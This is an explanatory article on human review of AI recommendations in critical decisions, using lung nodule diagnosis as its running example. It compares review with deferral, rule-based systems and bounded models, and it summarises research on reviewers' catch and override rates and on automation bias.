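# Human review of AI recommendations and rule-based alternatives in critical decisions

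## The designs being compared

In human review of AI recommendations, an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use human review for critical decisions, where errors can cause serious harm and are hard to reverse. An organisation can also keep an AI system from making every final decision by splitting the cases between the system and its staff, replacing the system with written rules, or letting the system act only within fixed limits. The case for human review rests mostly on the assumption that the reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers can measure how often reviewers notice these errors and how well plain rules do on the same cases.

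A spot on a lung scan, which doctors call a pulmonary nodule, makes a good running example because hospitals have tried or proposed several of these arrangements for chest imaging. Nodules turn up on about a quarter of all chest CT scans, and about 5% of them are cancer, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary-care doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*. Suppose a patient has a CT scan after a fall, and it shows a solid nodule 7 mm across. The hospital has to choose between sending the patient home, booking another scan and taking a tissue sample.

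### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, such as when the hospital investigates a benign nodule as a possible cancer. A false negative is a failure to flag something harmful, such as a cancer that the hospital judges to be benign.

The two errors, missed cancers and false positives, do very different amounts of harm. Five-year survival is about 65% for early-stage lung cancer and about 10% for late-stage disease, so a missed cancer can be fatal. A false positive leads to extra scans, worry and sometimes a needle through the chest wall, which can collapse a lung. False positives are also far more common than missed cancers. *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* gives false-positive rates for lung CT from 7.9% to 49.3%.

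This is why overall accuracy is a poor guide. A doctor who called every nodule harmless would be right about 95% of the time and miss every cancer. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that sorts normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. It describes a similar problem in an Indian study of about a million images. By the review's reconstruction of the counts, the AI raised 4 false alarms and was right 99.9% of the time, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal images, or one in three.

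Systems of this kind usually produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off means fewer misses and more false alarms. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that pushed sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that the system flags) above 99%. Specificity (the share of normal images that it clears) was then between 28% and 67%, so the AI flagged between 33% and 72% of the normal X-rays.

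### Rules and learned models

A rule-based system decides by explicit conditions that a person can read and apply. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest-imaging specialists, publishes a well-known one for lung nodules. For a single solid nodule in a low-risk patient, the table in Fleischner Society (2017) sets the follow-up by size. A nodule under 6 mm needs no routine follow-up. For a nodule of 6 to 8 mm, the patient has another CT at 6 to 12 months, and the doctor considers one more at 18 to 24 months. For a nodule over 8 mm, the doctor considers a CT, a PET/CT (a scan that also shows how much sugar the tissue absorbs) or a tissue sample at 3 months.

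A committee wrote that table, but it based some of the numbers on data. The 2017 edition raised the minimum nodule size for routine follow-up from 4 mm to 6 mm. 2 Minute Medicine's *Fleischner Society Guidelines, 2017 Update* attributes the change to large screening trials, in which nodules under 6 mm in low-risk patients had a cancer risk below 1%.

Other rules come almost entirely from data. The Mayo Clinic formula estimates the probability that a nodule is cancerous from six facts: the patient's age, smoking history and any earlier cancer outside the chest, and the nodule's diameter, whether it is in an upper lobe, and whether its edge is spiky. The formula multiplies each fact by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total x, and converts x into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Researchers fitted the weights to the records of 419 patients from the 1980s. The formula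 still counts as a rule, even though its weights came from data, because a doctor can read every term and redo the calculation by hand.

A learned model offers nothing comparable to read. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, tested a neural network trained on 16,077 nodules, 1,249 of them malignant. The network takes a 5 cm cube of the scan centred on the nodule and returns a risk of malignancy from 0 to 100%. Dinnessen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a "black box" and that they cannot determine precisely what drives its predictions.

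They compared it with the Brock formula, another fitted equation, whose scores follow nodule size closely. For a cancerous nodule in a 64-year-old man, the network estimated a 65% risk of cancer and the formula estimated 5%. British guidelines call for a fuller work-up at a Brock score of 10%, so the formula would not have sent him for one. But the network's developers had trained it on people in a screening programme, and it overestimated the risk in ordinary hospital patients. Where it predicted about 25%, the true figure was about 5%.

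That kind of slippage is a general risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists noisy input among the main sources of error in medical models, along with differences between the training data and the clinic, such as another manufacturer's scanner or another hospital's patients. Formulas fitted to one population can also be less accurate in others. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* notes that the Mayo and Brock formulas both do less well in Asian populations, where more people have had tuberculosis. With a formula, though, a doctor can see which term is causing the error. Brock adds risk for a nodule in the upper lobe, which is misleading in those patients.

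### One scan under five designs

Suppose the 7 mm nodule from earlier is cancer, but a network like the one above wrongly scores it at 2%, and the hospital has set its alarm threshold at 10%.

**AI alone.** The network reads the scan and its result goes straight into the record without a radiologist opening the image. If the network misses a growth, the patient is told that the scan is clear, and the mistake is discovered only when symptoms appear or a later scan shows the growth. The hospital can look for such misses by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared scans, as Nash and colleagues suggest for X-rays, but this audit measures the error rate and helps only the few patients whose scans are sampled. The network also uses only the information its designers give it. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a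 CT even if the X-ray is normal.

In **human review**, a radiologist sees the scan, the patient's history and the 2% score, and then decides. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* describes a roughly similar process at Kettering General Hospital in England, where an AI tool analyses the scan first and the radiology team then judges whether it needs further investigation. The wrong score does harm only if the radiologist accepts it. How well the design works depends on the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct (the catch rate) and the share of correct ones that they replace with a mistake (the wrong override rate). The 2% score also influences the radiologist, since people tend to follow automated advice even against evidence in front of them (automation bias).

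In **deferral**, the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Vasilev and colleagues reviewed studies of this design, in which the AI clears the X-rays it classes as normal and radiologists read the rest. One of the studies simulated it on 5,887 X-rays from Korean health checks. The AI cleared 2,526 of them (43%), including 18 that were abnormal. The other 3,361 went to radiologists, although 2,729 of them were normal. For a cleared patient, deferral is the same as AI alone, so the errors that get through are those where the score is wrong by a wide margin. No radiologist would see the 7 mm cancer that scored 2%, but one would have seen it if it had scored 12%.

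Under a **rule-based system**, the hospital switches the network off. A radiologist measures the nodule, finds 7 mm in the table and books another CT in 6 to 12 months. Nobody has recognised the cancer, but the patient will be scanned again. The timing of that scan matters. If the nodule doubles in volume in 400 days, which is slow for a solid cancer, it would grow by less than 1 mm in six months and could pass as stable. After a year it would measure about 8.6 mm, and doctors treat growth of 1.5 mm as significant. The rule also leads to many unnecessary scans, because fewer than 2% of solid nodules under 8 mm are malignant. Anyone reading the table can see that it would miss a 5 mm cancer in a low-risk patient, because it recommends no follow-up. The table excludes people under 35, people with a history of cancer and people with weakened immune systems, so a doctor has to decide about them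 without it.

**A learned model within fixed limits.** The network decides, but an explicit check can block or replace its decision. The hospital might require a repeat scan for every solid nodule of 6 mm or more, whatever its score. The network could then order more follow-up than the table would for such a nodule, but not less. The check catches the 2% error because the nodule measures 7 mm, but it would not catch a 5 mm cancer with the same score. It can also overrule a correct decision. A 9 mm nodule with a popcorn-like pattern of calcium is benign and needs no monitoring, but a check based only on size would still require a repeat scan. The idea comes from engineering, where designers put such limits on learned controllers for machines. The National Academies caution that most robotics problems are too complex for the versions that come with a mathematical guarantee.

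### Levels of automation

The idea of grading automation by how much it leaves to the person came from undersea work, decades before these systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms at different degrees of automation. Engineers still cite its ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing the whole job without asking the person.

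Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned this into a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed the level of automation to differ for each. In these terms, human review of the lung scan automates the analysis heavily and the choice of action only partly. A single ladder doesn't describe deferral well, because deferral is at the top for patients whom the AI clears and near the bottom for everyone else. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a radiologist who checks an AI's score is doing a different job from one who reads a scan without a score.

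### Two standards for "safer"

Calling one of these designs safer requires a baseline for comparison. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, set out two possible standards for successful human oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would have done unassisted. A design can easily meet one standard and fail the other.

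*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people judged cases with an AI prediction in view. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews and the other was to classify pictures of birds. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal while the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

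| Task | AI alone | Unassisted human | Human with AI | Better than AI alone? | No worse than unassisted human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 55% | 69% | No | Yes |
| Bird pictures (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 81% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Heart sounds, AI always wrong (Schlicker and colleagues) | 0% | above 58% | 58% | Yes | No |

On the hotel reviews, people scored much higher with the AI than without it, but four points lower than the AI alone. On the heart recordings, when the AI was wrong every time, participants overruled it often enough to score 58%, but they would have done better without its advice. The same was true when the AI was 50% or 60% accurate. In the opening block, when the AI was 90% accurate, they scored 81% and so failed the first standard rather than the second. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying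 each recording, half classified it first, and nobody switched procedure. The unassisted baseline comes only from the half who classified first, so its exact value is less certain than the overall pattern.

Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar split when they pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse by 0.23 than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better in each experiment. A hospital could therefore reach different conclusions about whether human review works depending on which comparison it reads.

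Which standard should count depends on the realistic alternative. Current UK rules require a person to sign every X-ray report, so the useful comparison there is with a radiologist working without the AI. Where a hospital could lawfully let the AI decide, the reviewer has to improve on the AI's decisions to justify the time. The second standard is harder to check than it looks, because it has to hold when the AI performs badly as well as when it performs well, and because the hospital needs a record of how its radiologists perform without the AI, preferably from before it installed the system. Both standards also need separate counts of misses and false alarms, because the percentages in the table weight the two equally, although they are not equal for the patient with the 7 mm nodule.

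## When a reviewer improves on the AI and when a reviewer makes it worse

Human review of an AI system's output improves accuracy only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Three rates are enough to work out whether that happens.

### The review formula

Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the wrong override rate f. After review, a decision can be wrong because the AI was wrong and the reviewer let its recommendation stand, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the AI was right and the reviewer replaced its recommendation with a mistake, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. Together:

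error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the AI alone has an error rate of e, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction f of its correct recommendations. Review then helps only if ec, the errors removed, exceeds (1 − e)f, the errors added.

The formula assumes that a caught error becomes a correct decision. This always holds for a yes-or-no question, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. But the patient with the 7 mm nodule had three possible outcomes, so a radiologist who rightly refuses to send the patient home might still order the wrong test. That case doesn't count as a catch.

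Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, and its reviewer has a catch rate of 60%. The AI makes 50 errors and the reviewer corrects 30 of them. Whether the review reduces total errors then depends on how many of the 950 correct recommendations the reviewer overrides.

| AI error rate | Wrong override rate | Errors by AI alone | AI errors left after review | Errors added by reviewer | Total after review |
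|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 4% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

At an AI error rate of 5%, the reviewer adds as many errors as they remove if they wrongly override about 3.2% of the AI's correct recommendations (30 out of 950). At an AI error rate of 1%, that threshold falls to about 0.6% (6 out of 990). The reviewer in the first row, who cut the errors by a fifth, would more than double the better AI's errors if the hospital bought it and nothing else changed.

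### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

The inequality holds only when c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical doesn't solve this, because a sceptical reviewer rejects more recommendations, both right and wrong, so c and f both rise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's general willingness to take advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. It covers 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People who started with the right answer kept it against wrong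 advice in 80% of cases, but people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in only 34%.

Those averages imply a catch rate of roughly 45% and a wrong override rate of roughly 18%, above the break-even rate of about 13%. Review would have raised the error rate from 23% to about 26%. Most of the damage came from people rejecting good advice, which critics of human review don't usually worry about.

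The loss can be larger when the AI is much better than the person. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting lies, a task people are known to do badly. Participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy scored 76%. They would have scored about 89% if they had followed the model every time.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms a person using it. That condition may not hold, because reviewers might learn. Their rates might also change for the worse, for example if the errors that remain in a better system are the hardest to see.

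### When some errors are worse than others

The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong for critical decisions. In the second row of the table, review raised the total from 50 errors to 58. Suppose the cases are lung nodules and the AI's 50 errors were 10 missed cancers and 40 false alarms. The reviewer catches 60% of each, leaving 4 missed cancers and 16 false alarms. Suppose also that in all 38 wrong overrides, the reviewer orders follow-up for a harmless nodule that the AI had correctly cleared.

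With review, the hospital has 4 missed cancers instead of 10, and 54 false alarms instead of 40. Review therefore prevents 6 missed cancers but adds 14 false alarms. If the hospital considers a missed cancer more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, it should keep the reviewer, even though the error rate went up. In general, the break-even wrong override rate rises in proportion to how many times worse the caught errors are than the added ones.

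If just 6 of the 38 overrides had dismissed cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, the hospital would be back to 10 missed cancers and would still have 48 false alarms, so review would have reduced neither. A hospital that defends human review by arguing that missed cancers are worse than false alarms therefore needs to know which way its radiologists err when they overrule the AI.

### Errors that the person and the AI share

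To catch an AI's error, a reviewer usually has to be able to get the case right without help and then keep to that answer when the AI disagrees. The catch rate is roughly the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer would get right alone, multiplied by the share of those on which the reviewer doesn't give way. If a radiologist would be right on 80% of the scans that the AI gets wrong, and keeps to the right answer on 80% of those, the catch rate is 64%. Another radiologist with the same overall accuracy might be right on only 40% of the AI's errors, because both tend to miss the same faint or oddly placed growths. If that radiologist also keeps to the right answer 80% of the time, the catch rate is 32%.

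*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical datasets that show this happening. Clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrong override rate | Break-even override rate | Better than AI alone? |
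|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 19% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | Yes |

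Clinicians caught the smallest share of AI errors when reading heart tracings, mostly because their own first answers were often wrong too. The AI was wrong in 252 decisions, and the clinician's first answer was also wrong in 169 of them. Clinicians corrected one of those 169. They kept their answer in 71 of the 83 decisions where they had started with the right one.

Campagner and colleagues found that in all four datasets where review failed, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that clinicians' overconfidence in their own first answers did more harm than deference to the AI. In those four datasets, when clinicians were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time, compared with 69% in the three successful datasets combined. When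 they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 66% of the time. Their review removed 1,028 errors and added 1,413. However, asking for a diagnosis first may itself have made clinicians stick to it.

Shared information can also mislead a reviewer who sees the AI's answer. In Amin and colleagues' model, the person treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when both relied on some of the same facts, an error called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who suspects cancer because of a blood test might count the test twice by taking the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI relied on the same test.

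In the model, the effect of AI assistance depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the two together.

### What it takes to guarantee a gain

Researchers use "complementarity" or "synergy" for a combination of person and AI that does better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and that the reviewer never departs from an answer on which both agree. The combination then does better than either alone if, and only if, reviewers who side with themselves against the AI are right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, this is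 the same condition as ec > (1 − e)f, but it is easier to check because a hospital only has to look at the overrides. Clinicians who sided with their own first answer against the AI were right between 39% and 49% of the time in the four unsuccessful datasets, and between 59% and 83% of the time in the three successful ones.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no sensible rule a hospital might use to settle disagreements between a person and an AI, such as trusting whoever is more confident, is safe in every situation. In their set-up, the person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is yes. Both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a probability of 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision.

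Peng and colleagues required only that a rule for combining the reviewer's and the AI's predictions never be less accurate than the worse of the two. They showed that the only rules that always meet this requirement follow the same party every time, except possibly when the other party is completely certain. Averaging the two probabilities or trusting the more confident party can be less accurate than either party alone.

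This is surprising because calibrated probabilities seem to contain everything a rule would need. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 95% chance of cancer, and 95 of them have it. The AI gives five of those patients a 40% chance, and two of the five have it. The doctor and the AI can both be perfectly calibrated. But a rule that trusts whichever is more confident would follow the doctor on those five patients and be wrong about three, while following the AI would be wrong about two. A rule for disagreements should be based on how often the doctor is right when the AI disagrees, which calibration over all 100 patients doesn't measure.

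The exception for certainty supports a narrow form of human review, in which the AI decides and the person overrules it only when it is obviously wrong. But the person must never be wrong when certain, and being right 95% of the time isn't enough.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that combinations usually fail. It covers only fixed rules and plain accuracy, and doesn't account for some errors doing more harm than others. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it: independent judgments, or data on how the person and the AI perform on the same cases, such as measured values of c and f.

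*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who lacks such data and doesn't know how good the AI is at the task, but wants a rule for using its estimates that is sure to help. Such a rule exists if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person and its estimates have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guarantee requires γ < δn. Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between their errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the person's judgments that is noise. When an expert's judgments contain little noise, the guarantee therefore allows very little shared error.

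Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiment results. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everybody makes all forecasts err in the same direction. They also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious view or to look for what people miss. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

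### What the pooled experiments found

The formal results don't show how often people and AI do better together in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review pooled experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and found that the answer depended heavily on which of the two was more accurate. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The pattern is also consistent with the formula, since a less accurate AI leaves more errors to catch.

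*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate current systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who analyzed those experiments, have since pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Almost none of these papers were in the earlier set. As of October 26, 2026, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35).

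Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. This puts speed, accuracy and essay quality on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, g = 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Converting g into errors per 1,000 cases requires knowing the spread. For example, g = −0.35 is a loss of 3.5 percentage points if participants' accuracy typically varies by 10 points, but 1.4 if it varies by 4.

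The 0.53 average, which comes from the comparison with people alone, is better supported than the −0.35. It is based on 1,955 measured effects from 451 experiments. Only 54 of those experiments also tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on 171 effects. Without eight outlying experiments it shrinks to −0.20, which is still negative and matches the direction of the 2024 result. The 0.53 may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

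AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. That is reassuring about copying errors, but these samples are too small to show how many eligible papers the agents missed.

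Vaccaro and colleagues examined which features of the experiments were associated with better results. AI helped people more when it was the stronger performer. Human-AI combinations also did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the findings as ideas for future experiments.

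### From the average to one hospital

A hospital can't decide from these averages whether to have radiologists review an AI. In the 2026 analysis, about 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer came from real differences between experiments rather than chance (the I² statistic). Some combinations did much better than −0.35 and others much worse. The pooled experiments also include both decisions and creative work such as writing. In the 2024 review, decision tasks showed a loss of 0.27, while creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically significant.

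The experiments may also underestimate what practised reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Results tended to be better in those conditions (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but the uncertainty was wide and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. It's also unclear how much this supports human review in hospitals, where a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a nodule was cancer, or never find out.

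Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone and still be bad at the task. An overall gain in accuracy can also hide a loss for one group of patients, and the usual definition of complementarity leaves out the size of the gain and the reviewer's time.

The hospital can estimate its own rates instead. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the workflow and counting how many the reviewers detect, which gives a catch rate. To estimate the wrong override rate, the hospital has to check the correct recommendations that reviewers changed, and with a very accurate AI this takes many cases. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer breaks even when they wrongly override about two of every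 300 correct recommendations. A sample of 300 correct recommendations is therefore too small to distinguish a reviewer who helps from one who does harm.

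## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

To correct a wrong recommendation, a reviewer has to notice that it needs checking, gather evidence, form a judgment, weigh that judgment against the AI's, and act on the disagreement. A failure at any step lets the error through. A reviewer who succeeds 90% of the time at each step they reach corrects only 59% of the errors.

Much of the early evidence on these failures comes from flight simulators. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, divided automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a growth that the software hasn't marked. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might send a patient home because the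 network scored a cancer at 2%.

### Noticing that a check is needed

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

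The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain the difference.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because it responded to more of the events that the aid did announce. An airline that looked only at the total would see the improvement but miss the new kind of error.

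Attention also fades with time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments mostly used brief signals, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

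In still images too, people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

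*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish targets from harmless items and how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Rarity had no significant effect on people's ability to tell the two apart. But it made them require much more evidence (by about 1.8 standard deviations), so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms.

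That figure may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, which rarely happens in a hospital. Professional status made no significant difference.

When an AI sorts cases, targets become even rarer among the cases it clears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nodules are cancer, and the AI flags 45 of the cancers and clears 760 of the 950 harmless nodules. The 765 cleared nodules include five cancers, or one in 153, compared with one in 20 before sorting, so a radiologist who rechecks them is looking for something more than seven times rarer. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, a hospital that buys a better AI should expect its radiologists to catch a smaller share of the AI's misses.

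An obvious failure can make reviewers pay attention again, at least briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct, visibly failed, or contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They resolved 12 of 24 defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that a single success may be enough to make people relax again.

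### Gathering evidence

The aid in Skitka's experiment also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

People who followed the aid when it was wrong might not have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked and trusted the aid more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The average was similar for a scenario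 about a car.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The evidence is indirect, since the scenarios showed students both readings and gave them no joystick to attend to. The conclusion does fit a simulator trial that Aviation Today (2000) describes, in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

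Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. A hospital that audits its reviewers by asking what they looked at could therefore get sincere but inaccurate answers.

Checking a recommendation doesn't help much if the reviewer uses the wrong test or misreads the result. Some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Showing reviewers more of the AI's work isn't a reliable solution either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reading a long log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people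 find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Forming a judgment

A reviewer who looks at the right evidence still has to understand it. In *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in an experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

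Participants caught 82% of the errors when the figure contained a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% when the AI had taken a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required applying the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Lack of knowledge also led them to reject good advice. On one table, the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason that few participants knew, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

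A recommendation can also change how much evidence a reviewer requires, even when it leaves accuracy alone. Signal detection theory makes this visible with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real targets the person reports, and F is the share of harmless items the person reports as targets. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A person with a higher d′ is better at telling targets from harmless items. A person with a higher threshold requires more evidence before reporting a target.

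Suppose a radiologist with d′ = 2 reads scans of 100 cancers and 100 harmless nodules. Lowering the radiologist's threshold from +0.5 to −0.5 reduces missed cancers from 31 to 7 but increases false alarms from 7 to 31. Accuracy is 81% at both thresholds, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a smaller shift of this kind. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, and others saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. A recommendation lowered people's threshold for reporting a theme by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and their threshold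 stayed close to that of people without AI.

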